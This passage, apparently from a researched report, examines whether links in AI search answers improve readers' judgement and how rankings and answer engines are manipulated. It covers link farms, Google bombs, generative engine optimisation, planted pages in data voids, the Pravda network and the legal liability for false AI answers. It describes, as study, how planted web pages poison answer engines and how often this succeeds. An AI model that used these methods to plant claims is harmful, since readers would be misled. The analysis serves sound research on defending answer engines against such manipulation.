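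Other measures detect part of what these miss. Xu and colleagues have a category for cited pages that disagree, but it can identify a conflict only if the overview cites both sides. The DeepTRACE test for one-sided answers checks whether the text leaves out a side, but it applies only to debate questions, so it would not cover a conflict over a bridge's opening date. To find out how often engines resolve factual conflicts without disclosing them, an auditor would have to search for the conflicting pages separately, as Liu, Ning and colleagues' annotators did, and then check whether the engine's answer mentions both sides.

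## Whether showing sources improves readers' judgement

Even if every link in a search engine's answer led to a real page supporting the claim beside it, readers would gain little unless the links made their beliefs more accurate. Researchers have tested this since 2023, but some measured only whether links make people trust an answer more, which is easier to measure than whether links help people judge it better.

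### More trust without better judgement

Links improve judgement only if readers come to accept right answers more readily than wrong ones. Suppose an engine gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. The table compares what readers accept with no links and with two hypothetical kinds of link.

| Invented example | No links | Reassuring links | Informative links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers that readers accept | 80% | 90% | 90% |
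| Wrong answers that readers accept | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Difference | 20 points | 20 points | 50 points |
| All answers that readers accept | 76% | 86% | 80% |

The reassuring links make readers 10 percentage points more likely to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong, so readers trust the engine more but are no better at spotting its mistakes. They judge 78% of answers correctly instead of 72%, but only because most of this engine's answers are right. Someone who believed every answer would score 80%. With the informative links, readers judge 84% correctly. In a survey that measured only trust in the answers, the reassuring links would still score higher.

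If links make people more confident in every answer, their calibration improves on answers they had doubted too much and worsens on those they already trusted too much.

### Links raise trust even when they are bad

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI answers to nine questions, including whether gun control affects crime and how often adults need vaccines. One group saw the answers as plain text and knew that AI had written them. Another saw the same words laid out like a featured snippet, and the researchers said AI had not written them. Other groups saw the AI answers with an added feature, such as links or coloured highlighting. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers combined these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

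People trusted the text 0.04 points more when they thought it came from ordinary search, though one of the researchers' own checks suggests this difference could be due to chance. Links raised trust by 0.09 points, a small effect. Another group saw a made-up percentage of users who had found such answers helpful. A high percentage raised trust by 0.21 points compared with a low one.

Links raised trust about as much when Li and Aral replaced one of them with a link that was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust was only 0.02 points lower than with valid links, a difference that could easily be chance. Links raised trust more among people without a college degree than among those with one.

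One of Google's answers was already wrong when Li and Aral collected it. Asked about government policy to fight inflation, Google included advice to increase public spending and cut taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article on how governments fight deflation. Anyone who opened that article had a good chance of discovering the mistake, but on average the links made people trust the answer more, and this was one of only three topics on which they clearly did so.

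In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Depending on the group, the answers had no citations, one or five, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. After the chatbot wrote each answer, the researchers' software searched Google for pages to cite. For some participants, the software instead cited pages found for other people's questions.

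Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so four more citations made little difference. After adjusting for age, education and other traits, Ding and colleagues estimated that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points. The effect was 0.27 points smaller for random citations, so citing pages unrelated to the answer still raised trust by about 0.13. A gain that small may be due to chance, because the analysis treated some 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave about ten.

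Participants checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or just under 10%. Ding and colleagues counted it as a check if someone rested the mouse on the citation number, which displayed the web address, even if they didn't open the page.

### Why bad links lowered trust in only one experiment

The two experiments used different kinds of bad links. Ding and colleagues' random citations were all unrelated to the question, and readers could see this from the address alone. Li and Aral replaced only one link in an answer, usually with a broken one, which looks normal until someone clicks it. Ding and colleagues' participants also chose the questions themselves, so they may have known enough about the subject to recognise an odd source.

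Checking can't explain the whole loss of trust in random citations. If it all came from the roughly one in ten answers that people checked, trust in those answers would have had to fall by nearly three points. But those answers still averaged 7.55, about the same as answers with no citations. Some of the loss may reflect chance differences between the 87 people who saw random citations and the 110 who saw valid ones.

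Even people who checked random citations showed no clear drop in trust in the chatbot's later answers. Finding that an engine has cited an irrelevant page is a reason to be more careful next time, but these readers seem to have treated it as a problem with one answer.

Both experiments are evidence that links can reassure people, but neither tested whether links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. To test that, researchers have to give people questions with known answers and record what they decide.

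### Links and correct decisions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 US adults in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each person answered eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They had help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta gave its answer alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both. The links were real and relevant and mostly led to accurate pages, even when Theta was wrong.

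| What Theta provided | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

When people saw only an answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that fewer than half the people in a trial run got right, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. Adding an explanation raised acceptance of both kinds of answer. Adding links raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. The informative links in the invented example had the same effect.

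Links appeared to help less when there was also an explanation, though the experiment was too small to be sure. A fluent paragraph may make people feel they don't need to check.

The links improved calibration much less. When Theta gave an answer with links, people decided correctly 73% of the time if Theta was right and 32% of the time if it was wrong. Their confidence averaged 5.50 and 5.43 out of 7, so they were almost equally sure in both cases. When Theta was wrong, adding links raised the share of correct decisions from 22% to 32%, but also raised confidence from 4.92 to 5.43.

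Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one chose the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so clicking may not explain the whole difference. Even after opening a link, people agreed with Theta's wrong answer in nearly two-thirds of their decisions.

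How often people check also depends on the setting. In an earlier study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT, and they opened sources at a rate of 64%, compared with 26% in the online experiment. Both rates are far above the 1% of visits in which Google users clicked a source inside an AI Overview, so links probably help less in everyday searches than they did in the experiment.

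The best display depends on how reliable the engine is. If people behaved as they did with Theta but the engine were right 91% of the time, they would make about 75% of decisions correctly with an explanation and links, and 70% with links alone. Links alone would do better only if the engine were right less than about 57% of the time. At 50%, the advantage would be about one point. Hiding the explanation to make people check the sources would therefore gain little on difficult questions and cost more on ordinary ones. (The estimate of 75% is probably too low, since people would learn to trust a better engine more than they trusted Theta.)

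Theta's links mostly led to pages with the correct answer, so a reader who opened one could discover that Theta was wrong. In a source conflict, the linked pages can repeat the engine's error. If an engine gives 1987 as the year the Bob Marley Museum opened and links to the museum's website and a travel blog, a reader could open both links, find the same count of six years, and become more certain of the wrong date.

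### A list compared with an answer

Search engines can show sources as links under an answer or as a ranked list. An early experiment compared a ranked list with an answer that had no sources. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked 90 people which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. Some used Bing's list of links, and the rest used a tool based on GPT-3.5, a language model OpenAI has long since replaced.

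On the four easier comparisons, both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time, and the AI users took about half as long. The fifth involved a Toyota 4Runner, and the AI tool often gave its cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task required the figure with them down. On this comparison, 93% of people with the list chose correctly, compared with 47% of those with the AI tool.

The two cargo figures measure different things, so they don't conflict, just as the advice-nurse numbers don't conflict because they serve different patients. People who visited a page about the car probably saw what each figure measured. The AI users saw one number, and none of those who received the wrong one searched again, so their success depended entirely on the figure the tool gave them. The two groups still rated their tools almost equally reliable.

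This result favours the list more strongly than any other experiment here, but it comes from a single question, which the researchers expected the model to get wrong. The AI tool had no links, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding them would have removed the difference. It also doesn't show that people with the list compared sources, since many found one page with all the measurements they needed.

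Lists of links may also help people learn more about a topic. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants. According to the abstract reproduced in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), people risk developing shallower knowledge from AI summaries than from web search, even when the core facts are the same. In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad attributes this to getting an answer without effort. The findings support Shah and Bender's argument that people learn by finding and combining sources themselves.

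According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 evaluators rated advice without knowing whether participants had written it after using AI or web search. They found the AI-based advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

However, deeper knowledge is not the same as better judgement between sources, since a person could write detailed, persuasive advice based on an inaccurate page. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* also notes that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, so people making a real decision might put more effort into either kind of search.

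### Marking doubtful claims

An engine could also mark the parts of an answer that are most likely to be wrong. Spatharioti and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 120 people, reported in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025). The tool, which used the older GPT-3 for this experiment, coloured a measurement red if the model had given that number a probability of 50% or less when writing it. For one group, it also coloured the other measurements green.

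On the question designed to mislead the model, 26% of people who saw no colours chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red marks and 58% of those who saw red and green. The marks worked by getting people to search again. Among people who saw colours and had asked for the whole comparison at once, 15 of 31 asked a useful follow-up question when the answer was wrong, compared with 5 of 24 when it was right. Without colours, only 2 of 19 did so in each case.

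Again, the ratings hardly changed. On average, people rated the tool's reliability 4.1 out of 5 without colours, 3.8 with red marks and 4.0 with both, and the differences could be due to chance. The marks had roughly doubled the share of correct decisions, so measuring only trust would have missed their effect.

The researchers made the marks unusually useful, though. They gave the model the true measurements for everything except the first search on the misleading question, so the red marks appeared where errors were likely, and searching again usually produced the right number. Even under these conditions, more than 40% of people who saw the marks chose the wrong car. A live search engine might instead mark the wrong claims, or repeat its mistake when asked again.

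Li and Aral also tested highlighting, which seemed to have the opposite effect. They marked statements with valid references in green, and claims for which they had found conflicting evidence online in orange. Overall, highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points. Li and Aral conclude that it lowers trust whether it signals high or low confidence, but nobody in the experiment saw green marks alone. Trust was 0.34 points lower with only orange marks than with both colours. If people saw each version about half the time, the version with both colours left trust almost unchanged.

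A loss of trust could be an improvement if the orange claims were doubtful. But a score on a seven-point scale has no correct value, so nobody can tell whether participants became too sceptical or not sceptical enough. If participants had estimated the chance that each claim was true, the researchers could have compared those estimates with the facts.

The highlighting also didn't lead people to investigate. People who saw it spent about five seconds less on each answer than people who saw plain text, whereas people who saw links spent about six seconds more. This may be because the highlighted answers had no links to open when someone doubted a claim. Spatharioti and colleagues' participants, by contrast, could search again. A warning is probably more useful when readers can easily check the claim.

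A mark based on the model's confidence would also miss many source conflicts. A model given several pages with the same miscount could assign 1987 a high probability, and the date would be marked green. Li and Aral's orange marks would suit the museum case better because they depended on evidence from the web rather than the model's confidence.

### Putting the disagreement in the answer

The orange marks could indicate that sources disagreed, but they were ambiguous. Li and Aral told participants that orange meant Google had either found content that was "likely different from the statement" or found nothing relevant. Readers could not tell which was the case, and if another source did give a different answer, they did not see it.

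Kim and colleagues have some evidence that people are less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicts itself. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83% of those with a consistent one. They could notice the contradictions without opening a link.

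That is encouraging for anyone who wants engines to report disagreement, but the contradictions were accidental and appeared on only three questions, which may have been easier than the others. A contradiction also makes an answer look careless. If an engine stated that its sources disagreed, the answer might look careful instead, and people might believe the engine's preferred answer more.

In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) recommend that engines highlight their confidence and put "contested claim badges" on claims that reputable sources dispute. They say both have been shown to reduce overreliance without slowing people down. But the research they cite appears to be that of Spatharioti and colleagues, who tested coloured numbers, not badges. The case for badges is therefore plausible but rests on evidence about a different kind of warning. Aral and colleagues themselves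 audited 2.8 million search results and did not measure how readers respond.

They also want every important claim to link to the passage that supports it. Most readers never click through, so quoting the passage in the answer would let more of them see it. None of these experiments tested quotations, though, and a quotation chosen to support an answer might work like Theta's explanations, which made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. For example, quoting the travel blog about the museum opening "six years later" would make 1987 more convincing.

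Quoting both sides would avoid this. An answer could give 1986, quote the newspaper's caption about the ribbon-cutting with the paper's date, and add that some travel pages put the conversion six years after Marley's death. Readers would see the conflict and what kind of source each date came from. On the present evidence, this is the most promising way to show a source conflict, because readers don't need to open links and have something better than a colour to judge by. But this conclusion is inferred from experiments on other displays, and readers may skip quotations as readily as they skip links.

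Links are still worth keeping beneath AI answers. They improved people's decisions in the only experiment in this report that tested them on questions with known answers, and showing more of them may encourage checking. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 59 of the 101 people who saw five citations checked at least one, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw a single citation. But Google doesn't always provide links. Aral and colleagues found that in 2025 its AI answers showed references for only 50% of searches about Covid, where a wrong answer could do serious harm, compared with 92% of other searches.

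Any of these displays may also lose its effect as people get used to it. Li and Aral's participants spent extra time on answers with links for the first three questions, then the difference faded. Ding and colleagues found no such decline in checking over ten questions. Each experiment typically took less than 20 minutes, while someone who uses Google every day could see hundreds of notices in a year. If most of them concerned trivial differences, people might stop reading them and miss one on an answer about a drug dose.

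## How rankings and answers are manipulated

Links and warnings help readers less when someone has written the sources to mislead them. A person who wanted people to believe that the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 could try to raise a page with that date in the rankings or get an answer engine to repeat it. Search engine optimisation (SEO) means changing pages or links so that a page ranks higher. Much of it is harmless, such as giving a page a clear title, but people have also used it to promote worthless or false pages since before Google existed.

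### Stuffed pages, link farms and Google bombs

Early search engines relied mainly on the words on a page, so site owners added words to attract visitors. According to Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content*, marketers in the 1990s and 2000s practised "keyword stuffing". They filled pages with popular search terms, sometimes hidden from visitors, or showed search engines a page full of keywords and people a different one.

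Links seemed harder to fake, because a page's owner doesn't usually control the pages that link to it. Owners got around this by trading links. Link farms, groups of sites that link to one another to raise their rankings, began in 1999 as a way to rank higher on Inktomi, a search engine whose results Yahoo used. Every month, Inktomi dropped pages with few incoming links from its index, so some businesses joined a farm just to stay listed. Some members soon cheated by accepting links from the rest and hiding the ones they owed in return, so farm managers had to start inspecting members' sites.

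A Google bomb made a page rank for words chosen by strangers, who used those words in links to the page. It worked because Google used the wording of links to describe the pages they pointed to. In 1999 a search for "more evil than Satan himself" returned Microsoft's home page. The most famous bomb targeted the White House biography of President George W. Bush, which was the top result for "miserable failure" by June 2005.

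Google was reluctant to alter results by hand, and at first called such pranks distracting but harmless to the overall quality of its search. It changed its algorithm in January 2007, after noticing that more and more people took the results for Google's own opinion. Searches for the phrase then mostly brought up articles about the prank.

People also used the technique against hateful pages. In 2004 the top result for "Jew" was an anti-Semitic website, until the activist Daniel Sieradski asked readers of his blog to link the word to Wikipedia's article. Google's software did not measure why people linked to a page, so it counted his supporters' links the same way as the pranksters'.

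### Three extra pages in the four-page web

The invented web of four pages shows how a link farm works. Page X, which gives the museum's opening as 1986, ranked above page Y, which gives 1987, only because the personal page B linked to X. Suppose Y's owner now creates three pages that link only to Y. The web has seven pages, so the lowest possible score falls from 0.15/4 to 0.15/7, or 0.02143. Each new page has this score, because nobody links to it, and Y's score becomes

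0.02143 + 0.85 × (0.43166/2 + 3 × 0.02143) = 0.2595

| Page | Before the farm | After the farm | After the farm, if random jumps lead only to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (travel guide) | 0.4625 | 0.4317 | 0.5405 |
| X (1986) | 0.2659 | 0.2231 | 0.2297 |
| Y (1987) | 0.2341 | 0.2595 | 0.2297 |
| B (personal page) | 0.0375 | 0.0214 | 0 |
| Each new page | – | 0.0214 | 0 |

The wrong year now ranks first, although nobody has changed a claim on any page. One new page would have cancelled out B's link and left X and Y tied, and two would have put Y ahead.

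The example also shows why people pay for links. The link from the travel guide, a well-connected page, adds about 0.183 to Y's score. That is roughly ten times the increase from a link on one of the new pages, which nobody links to and which add about 0.018 each.

In 2004 researchers at Stanford University and Yahoo proposed a defence called TrustRank. People check a small set of pages by hand, and the imaginary surfer's random jumps can land only on those pages. Trust then spreads from them along their links. The last column of the table shows the result if someone has checked only page A. The three new pages score zero and add nothing to Y's score, but B's honest link no longer counts either, so X and Y tie. TrustRank stops the farm by ignoring obscure pages, honest or not, and it uses no more information than PageRank does about when the museum opened.

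### How Google fought back

Search engines introduced the "nofollow" tag in 2005, mainly because spammers were leaving links in blog comments. The tag marks a link that shouldn't count as a recommendation. Google allows people to buy and sell links for advertising if the links are tagged nofollow or sponsored. Without a tag, paying for a link to raise a ranking breaks Google's rules, and so does sending someone a free product in exchange for a review with a link.

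Google then made two large changes to its algorithm. Panda, in 2011, lowered the ranking of sites full of thin or low-quality pages, and Penguin, in 2012, targeted artificial links. In 2014 Google also penalised private blog networks, in which one owner runs many blogs to link to a main site. Penalties for bad links created a new way to cheat, because a company could buy spam links to a competitor's site in the hope that Google would penalise the competitor.

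Google avoids revealing details that would help people game its results. It says it "learned this lesson the hard way" after its founders published a paper on PageRank in 1999. This secrecy is a sensible precaution against spammers, but it also prevents honest outsiders from checking how Google chooses between sources.

### From rankings to answers

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means changing what is on the web so that answer engines repeat or cite it. Aggarwal and colleagues coined the name in a 2024 paper. They found that adding citations to a page ranked fifth in the search results could increase its presence in answers by up to 115.1%, according to *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026). The figure is mainly of historical interest because the engines have changed a great deal since then. Not every such change is a trick, since real references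 also make a page more useful to people. But the figure measures only visibility, so a false page could have gained as much as a true one.

GEO is now a business. Companies rank themselves first in lists on their own websites, or pay Reddit users to post about their products, according to Axios. For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Liu, Hong and colleagues bought a GEO service for $14 and asked the seller to promote a research topic they had made up. The seller put 13 posts on five public websites. Within an hour of publication, one answer engine had cited a post and repeated invented details that the researchers had planted to trace it. This single purchase shows that such a service can work, but not how often.

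### An invented contest and an invented company

Early in 2026 Lily Ray, an SEO specialist, told the BBC journalist Thomas Germain that anyone could become a recognised expert by claiming to be one in a blog post. Germain wrote a post on his own website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", which described a South Dakota championship that never happened and ranked him first. The work took about 20 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*. A day later Google named Germain as the leading hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited the championship, according to a New York Times report in the Miami Herald. ChatGPT also repeated the claim.

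In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain described how Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to fool an AI system with her own article claiming that she had won a later contest. The system still named Germain as champion. He thinks the main reason was that other pages had repeated his claim by then. These included his own BBC article explaining that the claim was false, which may therefore have helped to keep it in the system's answers.

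In the hot-dog test, no page contradicted the false claim until Notopoulos wrote one, and hers was also false. In December 2025, Ahrefs, a company that sells SEO software, reported a test that came closer to a conflict between sources. It invented Xarumei, a maker of luxury paperweights, and asked eight AI systems 56 questions about it. According to PPC Land, Ahrefs then added an official FAQ to Xarumei's website and placed three false accounts elsewhere: a blog post, a Reddit discussion and an article on the publishing site Medium. These accounts contradicted each other. The Reddit discussion described a founder called Robert Martinez with a workshop in Seattle, while the Medium article described Jennifer Lawson in Portland.

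The Medium article misled the most systems. It debunked some of the made-up claims in the other two accounts, then presented new ones as corrections. Gemini, Google's AI Mode, Grok, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot all relied on it over the official page. Gemini's earlier answers had questioned whether the company existed, but now they named Lawson as the founder and gave figures of about nine employees and 600 paperweights a year. OpenAI's two models did much better, citing the official page in 84% of their answers. When that page stated that the company didn't disclose a detail, they didn't supply one.

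Roger Montti of Search Engine Journal objected that the test didn't show engines choosing lies over the truth. Xarumei's official page had no more standing than the Medium article, because nothing else on the web backed up the company. Xarumei mostly declined to give details on that page, while the false accounts supplied them. Montti also counted 49 of the 56 questions as leading. Asking for the defect rate of Xarumei's glass paperweights, for example, assumes that the company exists and makes them. Montti thought the test showed that engines favour pages that answer the question in specific terms.

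Montti is right that the engines had little basis for preferring the official page, but they could have detected that the accounts disagreed without knowing which page was official. Copilot combined details from all three accounts into confident answers that gave no sign of the conflict. Gemini did detect one conflict, telling the user that a location in the blog post was fictional, but it replaced that location with another fictional one.

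### The Pravda network and data voids

Governments and their supporters also try to influence answers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a language model, explains why its developers removed certain Russian websites from their data. In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 sites, now known as the Pravda network, that spread pro-Russian propaganda in several languages. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year, apparently meant mainly for language models' training data rather than for human readers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites' reliability, audited ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated the network's false narratives in about a third of responses. NewsGuard was asking about those narratives, so the share in ordinary conversations is presumably far lower.

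According to Guerra and colleagues, Alyukov and colleagues attributed the appearance of Kremlin-linked sites in chatbots' answers to data voids rather than to the flood of articles. A data void is a topic or search phrase for which the web has little or no reliable material. A chatbot that searches for an obscure rumour may find only the sites that started it.

The two explanations lead to different remedies. If the problem is volume, engines should block the network. If the problem is data voids, reliable publishers can help by writing about the rumours. But both explanations can be true, because a network that publishes millions of articles will be the only source on many obscure claims.

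Data voids were a problem for ranked lists first. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described several kinds. After a mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people searching for the town found posts that falsely blamed left-wing groups, because the posts were published before any official information. In 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" led to separate groups of pages with different political slants, so someone who used one phrase could easily miss the pages found with the other. Data voids may also explain the unreliable results for "engineered famine" and the AI Overview that named a winner of Jake Paul's fight before it happened.

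### How often planted pages get through

Guerra and colleagues imagine a parent asking whether Ulvexa, a made-up children's supplement, is safe when the only pages about it come from the people selling it. To measure this danger, they built 56 data voids, published one web page in each, and then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro in neutral, excited and sceptical tones.

The planted page appeared in 31% of responses, and in most of these the engine both used its content and linked to it. Pages on sites that search engines had indexed from the start, either automatically or at the researchers' request, appeared in 42.3% of responses, so pages on new sites left for search engines to discover must have appeared much less often. The engines attached a warning to only 26.8% of the planted content they used or cited, so about 22% of all responses used or cited planted content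 without a warning.

Asking sceptically helped only slightly, and the researchers found no large difference between the three engines, though they can't rule out smaller effects. This casts doubt on the idea that careful readers can protect themselves by the way they ask.

Liu, Hong and colleagues invented a concept that had never appeared on the web and wrote about it on public websites that answer engines often cite. Eight of ten engines cited their posts within seven days, including all four in the study that mainly serve the English-language web: ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and Google's. The researchers tried 22 such websites, and 15 had low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting.

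*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that posts by Liu, Hong and colleagues about other topics mostly failed to reach the engines' answers. The researchers also state that they haven't shown how to manipulate any answer at will. An invented topic has no opposing sources, so their success with one mainly shows that engines are weak in data voids, not that one false page could overturn a fact that many good pages support.

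The museum's opening date falls between these extremes. The web has a little good evidence for 1986, but several pages already point to 1987. Because repetition can affect a language model's answer, a few more pages with the wrong year could plausibly change it. Testing this would require planting false pages, which would mislead real readers.

### Pages that AI has written

Unreliable pages can also fill a data void when nobody is trying to influence an answer, because people use language models to produce cheap pages for advertising revenue. A chart in Flynn and Fischer's *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (2026) shows monthly ad requests on low-quality AI-generated pages rising from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. Ad requests don't measure readers or citations, but they give an idea of how fast such pages are spreading.

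Answer engines cite AI-generated pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four engines 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. Pangram classified about 16% of the pages as AI-generated.

| Engine | Share of cited pages classified as AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
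| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The true share is probably higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts by people, but it missed 31.4% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If it missed the same proportion of AI-generated pages among those cited, the overall share would be about 23%. Of the AI-generated pages, 97.1% came from outside the 25 most-cited websites, so an engine that used only well-known sites would avoid most of them. It would also lose the small sites that are sometimes the only good source on a subject.

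AI-written pages can be accurate, and Allaham and Diakopoulos didn't check the claims on them. The greater risk for resolving conflicts between sources may be that these pages copy one another. Graphite, a firm that advises companies on AI search, turned models' answers into web articles and gave the models those articles as sources. Over several rounds, the models became more likely to make the same recommendations. Axios points out that this was a simulation by a company with a commercial interest and doesn't prove that real engines are converging.

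### Google's rules on manipulating answers

Google used to define spam as deceiving users or manipulating its systems "into ranking content highly". On 15 May 2026 it expanded the definition to include attempts to manipulate the AI responses in Search, as Schwartz reported in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. PPC Land noted that the change only clarified that existing rules cover AI answers. Google also released a spam update in June, which Search Engine Roundtable reported as complete by the 26th.

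Google finds violations of its rules with software and sometimes with human reviewers. It can lower a site's ranking or remove it from the results, and the owner can ask for reconsideration after fixing the problem. The rules forbid producing large numbers of pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or AI wrote them. They also restrict outside content hosted mainly to exploit a site's reputation, such as payday-loan reviews on an educational website. For readers in the European Economic Area, Google may rank such content separately from the rest of the site but doesn't apply its usual manual penalty.

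Most of the listed offences involve volume, payment or concealment, but Germain's post involved none of these. It was a single page, published openly on its author's own website, and its only fault was that it was untrue. Google could still act under its general ban on deceptive techniques, but its software would first have to detect that the contest might be invented. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites a Cornell Tech paper on why the policy is difficult to enforce at the source.

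Google plays down the problem. Its spokesperson said in the Miami Herald article that the AI features use the same protections that block most spam from search, and that most of the examples were "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do". That is fair for hot dogs, since Gizmodo found flat search interest in the subject. It is less reassuring for products, which people do search for. Germain told Scientific American about finding manipulated answers on health and personal finance, including one that drew on a company's fake study of its own medical product.

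### Is a list or an answer easier to manipulate?

Planting a claim in a data void is easy under either system, because a page with no competitors can reach the top of a list. When other pages exist, the difficulty differs more between the two systems. Raising a page in a ranked list has usually required links from other sites, which take time to earn or money to buy. An answer engine can take a sentence from a page that ranks poorly for the user's own search, and an ordinary post on someone else's website is sometimes enough to plant a claim. But when Liu, Hong and colleagues published 40 posts on a blog they hosted themselves, no engine cited any of them within a week.

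An answer probably also exposes more people to a planted claim than a list of links does, though the difference may be smaller than it seems. When Agarwal and Sen hid AI Overviews, people clicked the first link about 23 times per 100 searches. In Guerra and colleagues' test, engines used or cited planted content from indexed sites in about 40 of every 100 responses. If warnings were as common in those responses as in the whole test, about 30 of the 40 had none. The comparison is rough because the studies used different engines and questions. The click rate may also understate exposure through links, because people curious about a strange new term would probably click more often than average, and some would believe the description under a link without opening it.

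Readers of a list of links can't see the three extra pages that put 1987 first, and would have no reason to suspect a link farm, but they can see whose page they are reading. Germain pointed out that someone who finds the hot-dog ranking on his own website might think "maybe he's biased". Guerra and colleagues add that a results page full of blogs and fringe forums is itself a warning that good sources are scarce. But an answer engine can turn the same pages into a fluent paragraph, with links that few people open.

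Repairs can be slow in both rankings and answers. The "miserable failure" bomb survived for at least 19 months after June 2005, partly because Google didn't want to intervene by hand. An answer engine that searches the web can change its answer as soon as it stops retrieving a false page, but someone has to notice the error first, which is harder when answers vary between users. Germain also invented a list of traffic police who were experts at hula-hooping, and Google's AI Overview still presented them as real when the Scientific American interviewer searched for them during the conversation. Removing a false page may not be enough if a model has learned the claim in training, as the Pravda network apparently intends, because the model could repeat it without retrieving any page.

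## Who can correct an answer and who is liable for it

When a web page contains a false claim about someone, that person can ask the author to correct it, or sue. If an answer engine generates a false claim that appears in none of its sources, the person can complain only to the company that runs the engine. Courts in the United States and Germany are now deciding whether such an answer counts as the company's own statement.

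### Pointing to a statement and making one

Suppose a blogger falsely writes that a restaurant gave 20 customers food poisoning, and a search engine lists the blog. In the United States, the restaurant can sue the blogger but usually not the search engine. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider", which here is the blogger.

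The protection depends on the word "another", because the law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. If an AI Overview quotes the blog word for word, Google can argue that the information comes from the blogger. If the overview states that the restaurant is known for food poisoning, it puts the blogger's accusation in Google's own words. If it adds that inspectors closed the kitchen, which the blog never claimed, Google can't attribute that claim to the blogger or anyone else.

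*Beyond the Search Bar* (Gray and Block, 2024) describes how chatbots blur the line between search engines, which link to websites, and creators of content. In a discussion for the Hoover Institution, the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer argue that Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content at all. A preliminary ruling in Bouck, described in Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), supports part of their argument. The court accepted that a platform's generative tools may make it a creator of unlawful content, but the ruling doesn't bind other courts. The hardest case, a summary in the engine's own words that stays close to what its sources say, is still unresolved.

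### The American lawsuits

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, the contractor's sales staff noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. Former customers told them that, according to Google search results, the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued the company. Wolf River alleges that none of the several sources Google cited for the claim contained it.

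James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, is suing Google for defamation in Illinois. *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a small site that reports on court filings, sets out his allegations. In May 2025 a Google overview stated that Keene was serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", but he says the Wikipedia article did not contain this claim. Google may have confused him with the suspected murderer he befriended in prison for the FBI. Keene complained three times that year and says Google apologised privately. He alleges that in June 2026 an overview again stated that he was serving a life sentence.

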